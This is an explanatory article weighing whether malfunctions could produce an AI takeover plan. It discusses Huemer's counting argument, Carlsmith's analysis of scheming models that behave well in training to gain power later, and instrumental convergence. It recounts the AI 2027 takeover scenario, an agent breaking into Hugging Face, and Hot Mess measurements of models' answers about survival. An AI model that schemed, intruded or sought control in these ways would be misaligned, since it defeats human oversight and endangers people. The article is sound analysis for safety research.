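# Could random errors lead an AI system to a plan to dominate humanity?

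## The argument that a malfunction would not add up to a takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. In some scenarios everyone dies, and in others people survive without a say in what happens. Estimates of the danger differ widely. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about the danger, expect human extinction if anyone builds machines far smarter than people with anything like today's methods, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues wrote in *The Problem* (2025). *The Problem* also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who once put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10% and another time put the risk above 50%. Many other people find the idea far-fetched.

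One argument is that a malfunction is very unlikely to produce a workable plan for taking control from people, because machines can go wrong in countless ways and very few of them amount to such a plan. The usual reply is that competence and aims are separate, so a system can have the wrong aim and still pursue it skilfully.

### Huemer's version

The philosopher Michael Huemer put the argument most clearly in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* (2023), a blog post for readers who had urged him to take the risk of extinction more seriously. Huemer writes that a computer error might well start a war if armed forces put weapons under AI control, but he doubts that an error could exterminate humanity. Extermination, he argues, would take a very complicated plan, with counter-measures against everything people would do to survive. Of all the sequences of actions open to a machine, only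 "an extremely specific, narrow path" leads to extinction. Huemer cannot see how a programming error, or an input unlike anything in the training data, would happen to set the machine on that path and keep it there.

Huemer's example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber car hit her as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her about six seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a person until it was too late, and the human backup operator was not watching the road. Huemer suspects that the bicycle caused the error, because the training data presumably included many pedestrians and many cyclists but nobody pushing a bike. No attentive driver would have made that mistake, and Huemer takes it to show how strange machine errors can be. But he also points out that the car only failed to brake. It did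 not swerve after her as she moved out of the way or leave the road to reach her.

If Huemer is right about the training data, the same car would probably have failed to recognize the next person with a bicycle too. That would make the failure a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction each time the task is repeated. An unstructured error follows no pattern and serves no aim, so a second attempt would probably go wrong differently or not at all. Huemer's point still holds if the error is systematic, because a car that never brakes for people pushing bicycles is dangerous but isn't trying to hit them.

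The car in this example could only steer, accelerate and brake, so it had few actions to plan with. Its accident is therefore weak evidence about how a machine that writes software and carries out tasks on the internet would fail.

### Training and agents

Huemer also applies the argument to the training of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with a fixed set of other numbers (the parameters), and calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Huemer imagines a person in a room doing these calculations by hand for a million years, using a book of 175 billion numbers, without understanding the question or the answer.

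The model's parameters start out random. In the first stage of training, a computer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and scores its prediction of each next word. The score, called the loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and continuing a physics paper or a legal brief well requires much more than grammar.

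Such a model continues text but does not yet answer requests reliably, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards. The model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code gives the right output. Developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring, and training keeps the habits that earn good scores, but nobody writes the model's aims into it line by line. A "programming error" in the old sense, one faulty instruction in a list, is therefore not the most natural picture of how these systems go wrong.

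An AI agent is a model of this kind running in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it finishes the task or someone stops it. Because the model receives each result, it can try another approach after an error message, so a mistake need not end the task, whatever the task is.

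Agents can also fail in ways that look quite different from the Uber crash. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) blames the incident on people failing to watch an expensive system they were running, and credits closer supervision since then for the absence of another on that scale. Closer supervision may well be the right remedy, but breaking into another company's computers normally takes a series of steps that build on one another. Huemer looked for such a series in the car's behaviour and did not find one. An intrusion is still very far from a takeover, but the 2018 car is no longer a representative case.

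Huemer's second formulation concerns training. He thinks it highly unlikely that the set of parameters that minimises the loss will be one of the tiny number that lead a machine to some extinction-causing sequence of actions. This places the accident in the making of the system rather than in one bad moment on the road. It also raises a difficulty that the first formulation avoids, because gradient descent moves parameters towards whatever performs well rather than choosing them at random, and performing well at long tasks requires making steps fit together.

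### The premises

Widened from extinction to takeover, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A takeover needs many steps that fit together.
2. Nothing selects errors for fitting together.
3. The space of mistaken conclusions and actions is vast, and few of them are takeover plans.
4. Therefore an error is very unlikely to yield a takeover.

Most people who fear a takeover would grant the first premise, and their own scenarios illustrate it. The best known is *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes one of its endings at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In that ending, a superintelligent system waits until the problem of controlling it looks solved, then spends about three months covering open land with factories and solar panels. It releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological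 weapons in major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray once they have infected almost everyone, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. If the infection did not spread quietly, people would have time to isolate themselves, and without the factories there would be nobody to build the drones. Gyges adds that present systems need people to provide electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock, so a plan that removes people has to replace all of that first. The system in *AI 2027* kills people because they have become an impediment to something else it is doing, and the scenario includes no malfunction along the way.

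The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Selection, in this sense, means keeping the combinations that work and discarding the rest, as a breeder or an engineer with a test bench does. Misprints in a railway timetable are not selected in this way, so they may send a few travellers to empty platforms, but they do not route every train in the country to the same siding. Suppose a plan contains twenty points at which the system must choose among ten actions, only one of which allows the plan to continue. A system choosing at random would complete the plan with a probability of (1/10)²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Even if half of the actions at every point would do, the probability would be (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. These probabilities can be multiplied only if each choice is a separate random draw, so the calculation does not apply if a single cause lies behind all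 the choices, however long the plan is.

The third premise makes this a counting argument, which judges an outcome likely or unlikely by how many of the possibilities contain it. *The bullseye framework*, another sceptical essay, counts possible AI systems instead of possible errors. It argues that countless possible systems with general intelligence could not dominate the world, and that eight billion examples already exist, namely human beings. In both arguments, the number of possibilities does not determine a probability unless one also knows how likely each possibility is.

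The argument concludes only that a malfunction is unlikely to lead to a takeover. Huemer's accidental war would satisfy none of the premises but could still kill a great many people.

### Erroneous actions and erroneous conclusions

The third premise speaks of conclusions and actions in one breath, but they give two different arguments, and the replies strike them differently.

The first possibility is that the errors occur in an AI system's actions. If an agent that handles orders for a warehouse starts to act wrongly, one wrong action will not produce a takeover. A great many actions would have to go wrong in ways that fit together, while the rest of the system's activity still concerned orders and stock. If the errors are unstructured, the arithmetic above applies fully, and Huemer seems to be right about this case.

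Now suppose that the system performs every action competently but reaches a mistaken conclusion about what to do, such as, in the extreme case, "I should rule humanity". One error is then enough, because a system that is good at its work will make the later steps fit together, as it would in any other job. The argument against a takeover then depends on such conclusions being rare among mistaken ones, most of which concern things like the capital of Australia or which file to delete. They may be rare, but that is a far smaller obstacle than twenty coincidences in a row, and its size depends on where a system's conclusions about what to do come from.

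It is also odd to call "I should rule humanity" an *erroneous* conclusion, because that implies that checking the reasoning would reveal a mistake. In a 2021 New York Times interview, *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, Pinker said that people's values and goals are ultimately neither rational nor irrational. He credited David Hume with the point that no rational argument shows why someone should prefer health to sickness. Pinker was not talking about machines, but if the same is true of them, a system could aim to rule without any error in its logic or its facts, and better reasoning would not necessarily remove the aim. The error would be the gap between what the system pursues and what its developers intended, which the field calls misalignment.

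### The main reply

The error may be in the system's goal, in which case the system can competently plan how to achieve the wrong thing. A driver who types the wrong town into a satellite navigation system can make every turn correctly and still arrive in the wrong place because of that one mistake. Bensinger and colleagues argue similarly that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. Such a system would need a mistaken goal and high capability, meaning the ability to bring about results across a range of tasks, whatever their purpose. A commenter on Huemer's post made much the same point, arguing that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, already aims to win and need not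 be conscious to do so. Huemer holds that extinction scenarios depend on machines literally having desires as people do, so the two sides disagree about what having a goal involves.

If machines did have desires, he thinks their makers would probably give them benevolent ones and would keep huge starting advantages over them, much as a dull guard outside a prison cell can hold a genius inside it. These arguments are about motive and power, however, and accepting or rejecting them doesn't settle anything about malfunctions.

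### Pinker and Alexander

The most public version of the dispute also concerned motive and power. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He maintained that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips consumes everything as raw material, including human bodies. The machine in this scenario works perfectly, so the improbability of a lucky malfunction cannot be what makes it preposterous.

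Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that his argument doesn't depend on the idea of intelligence that Pinker criticizes. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He recalls that in 2022 critics pointed out that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. GPT-4 could, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved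 Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander adds that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without special training in each, and psychologists have found a similar general factor across the abilities of rats and other animals.

This disagreement bears on the second half of the main reply, the claim that competence would supply the plan. If abilities develop separately, a system with a bad aim might be superb at writing code but so poor at logistics or at deceiving people that its plan would fail. If abilities rise together, the system would have those skills too. The record since 2019 favours Alexander on the overall trend. It is less clear that the particular skills needed for a takeover keep pace with the average, and Pinker's point about observation and experiment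 still has some force there, because nobody can practise a takeover.

Pinker's long answer of 23 November compares the ending of *AI 2027* with Alexander's published odds of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three. He notes that *AI 2027* named 2027 as the single most likely year, although its median dates were somewhat later. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that grades both men in Rand's voice, reports Pinker's view that such figures are "moods with decimal points". By Robbins's account, Pinker thinks the machines' dependence on people for chips and electricity is a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand the power over. If Alexander is right about that, the first premise is weaker, because a takeover that people help along has fewer counter-measures to defeat and could happen in more ways than Huemer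 described.

In 2022, Pinker had already mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". His objection is that the machine would have to want something nobody gave it, which differs from Huemer's objection that it would have to blunder into a plan. A commenter on the Alignment Forum thread *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes the line and complains that Pinker overlooks instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If that claim holds, a system could seek control without any lust for domination, and a great many mistaken goals that don't involve ruling anyone could lead to a takeover plan.

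## What a vast space of possible errors shows about probability

The third premise is about the number of possible mistakes. Turning that number into a probability requires a measure, a rule that assigns each possibility, or each group of possibilities, a share of a total of one. For example, someone dialling a seven-digit telephone number can get exactly one digit wrong in 63 ways. Because fingers mostly slip to a neighbouring key, a few of those 63 wrong numbers receive nearly all the misdialled calls. If the slips were random, each would receive an equal share. There are 63 possible errors in both cases, so the count alone does not determine how likely each error is.

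Mathematics alone does not settle which probability measure is right. The standard axioms require only that no probability be negative, that the whole set of possibilities have a probability of one, and that the probabilities of separate outcomes add up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, they do not determine the starting values.

### Equal shares

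The usual way to fill the gap is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours one over another. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability similarly in 1814, as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that one is equally undecided about each case. This works well for dice, but for AI errors the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who divides the outcomes into "takeover" and "no takeover" gets a probability of one half for takeover. Someone who lists a million mistaken conclusions, of which "I should rule humanity" is one, gets one in a million. Splitting that conclusion into a thousand variants (ruling openly, ruling through a puppet government and so on) raises the figure to about one in a thousand, though nothing about the machine has changed. If the list is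 infinite, its items cannot all be equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one.

Two ways of dividing the same possibilities can give different probabilities even when neither is silly. Huemer worked on this problem in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), long before he wrote about AI. In one of his examples, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, and the task is to find the probability that she took less than an hour and a half. If all durations are equally likely, the answer is one half. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if it was above 66.7. If all speeds are equally likely, the answer is two thirds.

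Huemer proposes applying the principle to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose that someone draws a marble from a bag of red, blue and green ones, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on, so the principle applies to the three colours rather than the lamp's two states, and the probability that the lamp is on is one third. Sue's speed likewise determines how long her trip takes, so Huemer applies the principle to her speed and gets two thirds.

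This remedy weakens his own argument about AI. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* starts from a "huge space" of possible sets of actions, but as with the lamp, something more basic determines a machine's actions, in this case its parameters and inputs. The second version of the argument counts sets of parameters, which are more basic, but training determines those and does not make them all equally likely. Applying the rule fully would mean assigning probabilities to ways of training a machine. People know a good deal about how they train machines, so there is little reason to treat those ways as equally likely.

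Huemer could answer that he never relied on equal shares, and that is a fair reading of the post. But then the size of the space supports his conclusion very little, and his argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, that nothing selects errors for fitting together.

The 2009 paper also shows how much the probability of a sequence depends on whether its steps are treated as separate. Its main subject is induction, the practice of expecting more of what one has already seen. If every possible sequence of results is equally likely, each new result is like another toss of a fair coin, and past results are no guide to it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of 1,000 ravens, of which someone has seen 100, all black. If every way of colouring the rest black or white is equally likely, the probability that they are all black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰, and the observer has learned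 nothing about them from the first 100. Huemer avoids this by spreading probability evenly over the possible values of the underlying chance of success, *c*, because the chance explains the results. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then the average of *cⁿ* over all values of *c* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). After 98 successes, the probability that the next result is also a success is 99%.

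In the plan with twenty decision points, half of the actions were acceptable at each point, and separate choices completed the plan about once in a million attempts. If instead a single unknown factor, such as the system's general skill, sets the same chance of a good choice at all twenty points, and every value of this chance is equally likely, the probability of completing the plan is 1/21, or nearly 5%. This 5% isn't a credible estimate, because an even spread over levels of skill is as arbitrary as an even spread over actions. But the two assumptions give probabilities for the same plan that differ by a factor of about 50,000.

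The principle still has defenders. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, uses a thought experiment in which confidence in any one outcome should fall as the number of possible outcomes grows. That seems right when a prize is behind one of a thousand doors and nobody has any hint about which. Counting the doors is then a reasonable way to set an initial probability, but anyone who learns how the organisers choose the door should rely on that instead.

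### Blind choice and search

Suppose a plan has ten steps with ten options at each, only one of which is right. There are ten billion (10¹⁰) possible sequences, so a process that picks whole sequences at random finds the plan once in ten billion tries on average. Now suppose the process works on one step at a time, and some mechanism detects each correct choice and keeps it. Each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so each step takes ten guesses on average and the whole plan takes about 100. If the process also avoids repeating wrong guesses, it needs about 55. A thief can open a cheap combination lock similarly, by feeling for a click on each wheel.

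Most real searches fall somewhere in between, because feedback arrives only after several steps. If it arrives after every block of steps, and the process guesses a whole block at a time, the average number of guesses grows like this:

| Feedback arrives after | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| every step | 100 |
| every 2 steps | 500 |
| every 5 steps | 200,000 |
| all 10 steps | 10,000,000,000 |

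Pinker's point about experiment applies to the last row, since a system would get feedback on a whole takeover at most once. But it could practise parts of a takeover separately. A system can try, fail and try again at earning money, finding weaknesses in software and persuading people, and a model that has read about other people's attempts need not start from nothing. How much this shortens the search depends on how well the parts fit together when the system first combines them.

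Huemer's argument therefore works for unstructured errors, which are blind in the relevant sense, but not for the products of search or selection, however large the space of possible errors is.

The same mistake appears in a discredited argument against evolution. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* describes how creationists calculate that a working protein has one chance in 10⁷⁷, or even 10¹⁵⁰, of arising, and compare its assembly to a tornado putting together a Boeing 747. The calculation assumes that all the parts must come together at once. Mutations are random, but organisms with harmful ones tend to leave fewer descendants, so useful changes accumulate over generations. New proteins also tend to be modified versions of old ones. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so turning one into the other takes a modest number of changes rather than a new random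 pick from all possible proteins.

Counts of this kind can make even existing things look impossible. Gyges cites a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They illustrate the difficulty with the 10²⁷⁰ or so situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. Whether or not their formal proof is correct, language models have such conversations without checking the situations one by one.

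The protein comparison removes one objection to the idea that training could produce a takeover plan, but it gives no reason to expect one. Natural selection finds proteins that help organisms reproduce because it keeps the ones that do. Training finds behaviour that scores well, and developers don't set out to reward plans for taking power. Such a plan would have to be a by-product of selection for something else, for instance if training for skill at long tasks also gave the system a bad goal.

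### A billion attempts

Repetition can also make an unlikely outcome likely, even without selection. If each run of a system has a probability *p* of arriving at the plan, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* runs does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For the blind process above, with *p* = 10⁻¹⁰, that probability is about 9.5% after a billion runs and about 63% after ten billion.

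These figures are very sensitive to *p*. If *p* is about one in a million, as with twenty separate coin tosses, a billion runs would produce about 950 complete plans. If *p* is (1/10)²⁰, as with twenty choices among ten actions, the probability of even one complete plan in a billion runs would be about one in a hundred billion. Repetition therefore makes a rare error likely only if the number of runs approaches or exceeds 1/*p*, and nobody knows *p* to within many powers of ten.

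Runs are independent if the result of one does not change the probabilities for the others. Runs of copies of a single model are not fully independent, because the copies share parameters and therefore flaws. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a model has a flaw that leads one run in a million to the plan, and that without the flaw no run ever reaches it. The probability for a single run is still 10⁻¹⁰. But the probability that at least one of a billion runs reaches the plan is now about one in 10,000 instead of 9.5%, because no run can reach it unless the model has the flaw. If the model does have the flaw, about a thousand runs reach the plan. For a given average rate, shared flaws thus make the plan less likely to appear at all, but when it does appear, it tends to appear in many runs, and a thousand copies that go wrong in the same direction may be harder to deal with than one.

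A hit in this calculation means only that a run settles on the right sequence of actions. People might still interrupt the run, and a near miss might lead them to change the system, so the old value of *p* would no longer apply.

### Counting goals instead of errors

People who fear AI also count possibilities, but they do so to argue that danger is likely. Gyges traces one such argument to a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky pointed out that any claim about every mind whose design fits into a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. That is a good reason to think that a dangerous mind is possible. Gyges argues that Yudkowsky later moved from this possibility to a forecast, when he and Nate Soares wrote in 2025 that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The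 forecast would follow from the count only if developers drew minds at random. Gyges adds that defenders of the argument tend to retreat to the claim about possibility when challenged.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examined a more careful count. He asked whether an advanced model might behave well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will score highly only if its goal is closely tied to the coins or to the reward itself. A schemer's goal can be almost anything that reaches beyond the training task, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness for all time. With any of these goals, scoring well may be the best way for the model to avoid modification until it has the power to get what it wants. On this count, there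 are more possible schemers that score highly than non-schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not endorse it. He notes that most arrangements of car parts are not a car, yet people build cars. He also compares training to Bob's choice of where to eat. If Bob prefers Mexican food but his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the number of restaurants is a poor guide to where he went. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the argument strictly needs a measure rather than a count, because the space of possible goals seems to be infinite.

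Carlsmith's toy calculation resembles the ten-step plan. He makes up a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals that remain possible. A hundred steps are then enough to overcome the ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But the halving helps only if training favors non-schemers over schemers. Both are assumed to score highly, so their scores won't differ unless scheming puts a model at some disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, because a schemer must keep working out whether to act yet, and that extra reasoning may make it worse at its tasks.

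He finds a looser version more persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score highly, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them all. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, if developers train it by ordinary methods on long, realistic tasks. He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and his estimate also reflects many other considerations.

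### The attack on Carlsmith's count

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay on their blog AI Optimists. Their main argument is a parody that applies the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to be wrong about new examples than to be right about them, so by that reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit.

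Belrose and Pope count the possible ways of answering for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign answers to questions. The network trained on only 992 problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million assignments get all 992 right, and the share of these that also get at least half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. The network still learned to add, even though networks that fit their training examples and fail on new cases can exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks. Close to an ordinary network that got 98.5% of new cases right, they found others that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new cases,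 where guessing would score 50%.

Belrose and Pope conclude from this that equal shares are a bad model of training, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The first conclusion seems right, but the second needs more support, because rejecting one reason to expect schemers doesn't give us a reason to expect none. They offer some evidence that training disfavours scheming, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but they give it only a few sentences.

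The best reply to the parody is that it counts the wrong things. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that counting possibilities and favouring simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. Suppose programs are 100 bits long. If a behaviour requires 20 particular bits and the rest can be anything, 2⁸⁰ programs produce it, while only 2¹⁰ programs produce a behaviour that requires 90 particular bits. If every program is equally likely, the simpler behaviour is 2⁷⁰ times as likely. Addition is much simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers, so by this count networks should often generalise, as they do. Byrnes thinks the same method still favours misaligned goals, because "helpfulness" takes more bits to specify than whatever happens to be simplest.

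Another participant in that discussion asked what counting the possibilities adds once they have different weights. After a coin has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, however many other values the bias might have had. The reply was that one can always count the possibilities and then multiply by the weights. That is correct, but it means the conclusion depends on the weights, which was the questioner's point. Gyges uses a similar weighting, in which short programs get most of the probability, to argue that the enormous size of a space is no cause for alarm. Both sides therefore use the same kind of measure, but they still disagree about which goals are simple for a real network that has already learned a great deal about people.

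Carlsmith himself replied that the success of ordinary learning is evidence about one tendency of training and may not be evidence about another. Similarly, knowing that Bob played golf instead of going to any of a thousand cinemas doesn't help much in guessing which restaurant he chose. A schemer need not overfit in any obvious sense, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. This reply seems to me the harder one to answer, and it shifts the dispute to what makes networks generalise and whether that also makes scheming less likely.

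*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the choice of an AI's goals with a puzzle about drawing a random chord, a straight line from one point on a circle to another. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint anywhere in the disc. A commenter objected that the choice of method hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals are rare under almost any reasonable measure. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The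 author accepted that counts give some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers train systems. At least for someone who knows almost nothing about the training process, that position is more defensible than saying that counts give no evidence.

### Accepting one count and rejecting the other

Belrose and Pope themselves point out that Huemer's rule about explanatory levels could rescue Carlsmith's count if an AI's goal explained its behaviour, with one part of the system holding the goal and a separate part working out how to achieve it. But they think a trained network is a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and that talk of its goal only summarises what it does. On this view, behaviour is more fundamental than goals, and there is no underlying list of goals to count.

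Huemer's rule makes it hard to use his count of actions as evidence against a takeover. If a machine's goal explains its actions, we should count possible goals instead, and many of them might lead to the same dangerous plan. If the goal doesn't explain the actions, Carlsmith's count of goals loses its justification, and Huemer can consistently reject it because he doubts that machines have desires. But that doesn't support Huemer's own count, since the machine's parameters still explain its actions and its training still explains its parameters.

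One can even accept both counts as rough guides to different machines, since Carlsmith assumes a model that pursues goals and understands its situation, while Huemer has in mind a calculating machine with no aims of its own. But it is inconsistent to dismiss the number of bad goals because training is not a random draw, and then treat malfunctions as if they were one. People who take the number of bad goals as proof of danger but dismiss the number of harmless malfunctions are also being inconsistent. Both sides need evidence about which errors and which goals training favours.

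## Random and systematic error in AI systems, and how they are measured

Giving a system the same task many times can show whether its errors follow a pattern. The error is systematic if the system goes wrong in the same direction every time, but if its answers scatter, at least part of the error is random. Statisticians call the systematic part bias, a term unrelated here to prejudice, and measure the random part by the variance.

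### Bias and variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and a model answers 106, 108, 110 and 112 in four runs. Its average answer is 109, so it is 9 too high on average, and bias² is 81. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average, here (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The average squared distance from the right answer is 86, which is the sum of the two:

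Error = Bias² + Variance

This holds for any set of answers, because their deviations from their own average cancel out. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

This model's error-incoherence is 5/86, or about 0.06, so nearly all of its error is systematic. A model that answers 91, 97, 103 and 109 is right on average. Its error of 45 is all variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

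The ratio is easiest to interpret for pass-or-fail tests of code. If a model's code passes a test in 24 of 30 runs, the error is 0.2, bias² is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16. The error-incoherence is then 0.8, the same as the pass rate. Over many tests with equal weight, error-incoherence is the probability that a fresh run would pass a test the model has just failed, which is close to the idea of an unstructured error.

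Multiple-choice answers need a different formula, because options such as A and C can't be averaged. The error is the average loss over the runs, with the right option in place of the actual next word. The model's typical answer is the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across runs, rescaled so that the results add up to one. The loss of this typical answer serves as bias², and the rest of the error is variance. Suppose a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.9 in one run and 0.1 in the next. Its average loss is 1.20. The typical answer is 0.5 for each option, with a loss of 0.69, which leaves a variance of 0.51 and an error-incoherence of 0.42. A model that gave the right option a probability of 0.3 in both runs would have the same average loss, but all of it would be bias.

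### The survey behind the "hot mess" hypothesis

Many takeover scenarios involve a machine that pursues one wrong goal consistently. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Coherence here means the degree to which a system's actions serve the same ends across time and situations, which is broader than consistency between repeated attempts.

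Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 people he knew, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including one of the four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He shuffled the lists and did not tell anyone the hypothesis. The more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group tended to judge it. This was true of living creatures, organisations and AI models.

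The design is weak, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. It relied on the impressions of eleven acquaintances, who largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The question about coherence also combined how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with how far the entity undermines itself. A thermostat looks very coherent by the first standard, but only because it does one thing. People have many goals, so an observer will often fail to see which one an action serves and may wrongly judge the person incoherent.

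### The Hot Mess experiments

In January 2026, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues published measurements where earlier work had relied on impressions. Their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of these can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. To study the effect of size, they also tested two older kinds of model, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Far stronger models have come out since.

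The tasks all had known right answers. They included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models acted as agents and tried to fix 500 real software problems, and unit tests checked the results. Another set asked questions such as whether the model would want to survive. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different selections of example questions before the real one and ran each version three times. They found that 30 answers gave stable averages over a whole set of questions, though not for every single question.

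Across all these tasks, the models' errors became more random the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. The same was true of coding attempts with more actions. Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. In an extreme example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every run.

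A constant drift in a wrong direction would usually produce the opposite trend. Suppose each step of a task adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a drift of 0.1. Random errors partly cancel, so the variance after *n* steps is *n*, but the drift adds up to 0.1*n*, and bias² is 0.01*n*². After ten steps, the variance is 10, bias² is 1 and error-incoherence is 0.91. After a thousand steps, the variance is 1,000, bias² is 10,000 and error-incoherence is 0.09. The comparison is loose because a test score cannot drift without limit, but the rise in error-incoherence in the experiments is some evidence that these models had no such drift.

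Larger models made fewer errors on all the MMLU questions, but the effect of size on the kind of error depended on difficulty. On easy questions, where Qwen3's largest model reasoned only briefly, larger models' errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more random, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size about as fast as it did on easy questions, but variance fell much more slowly. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's errors did not become more random with size. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

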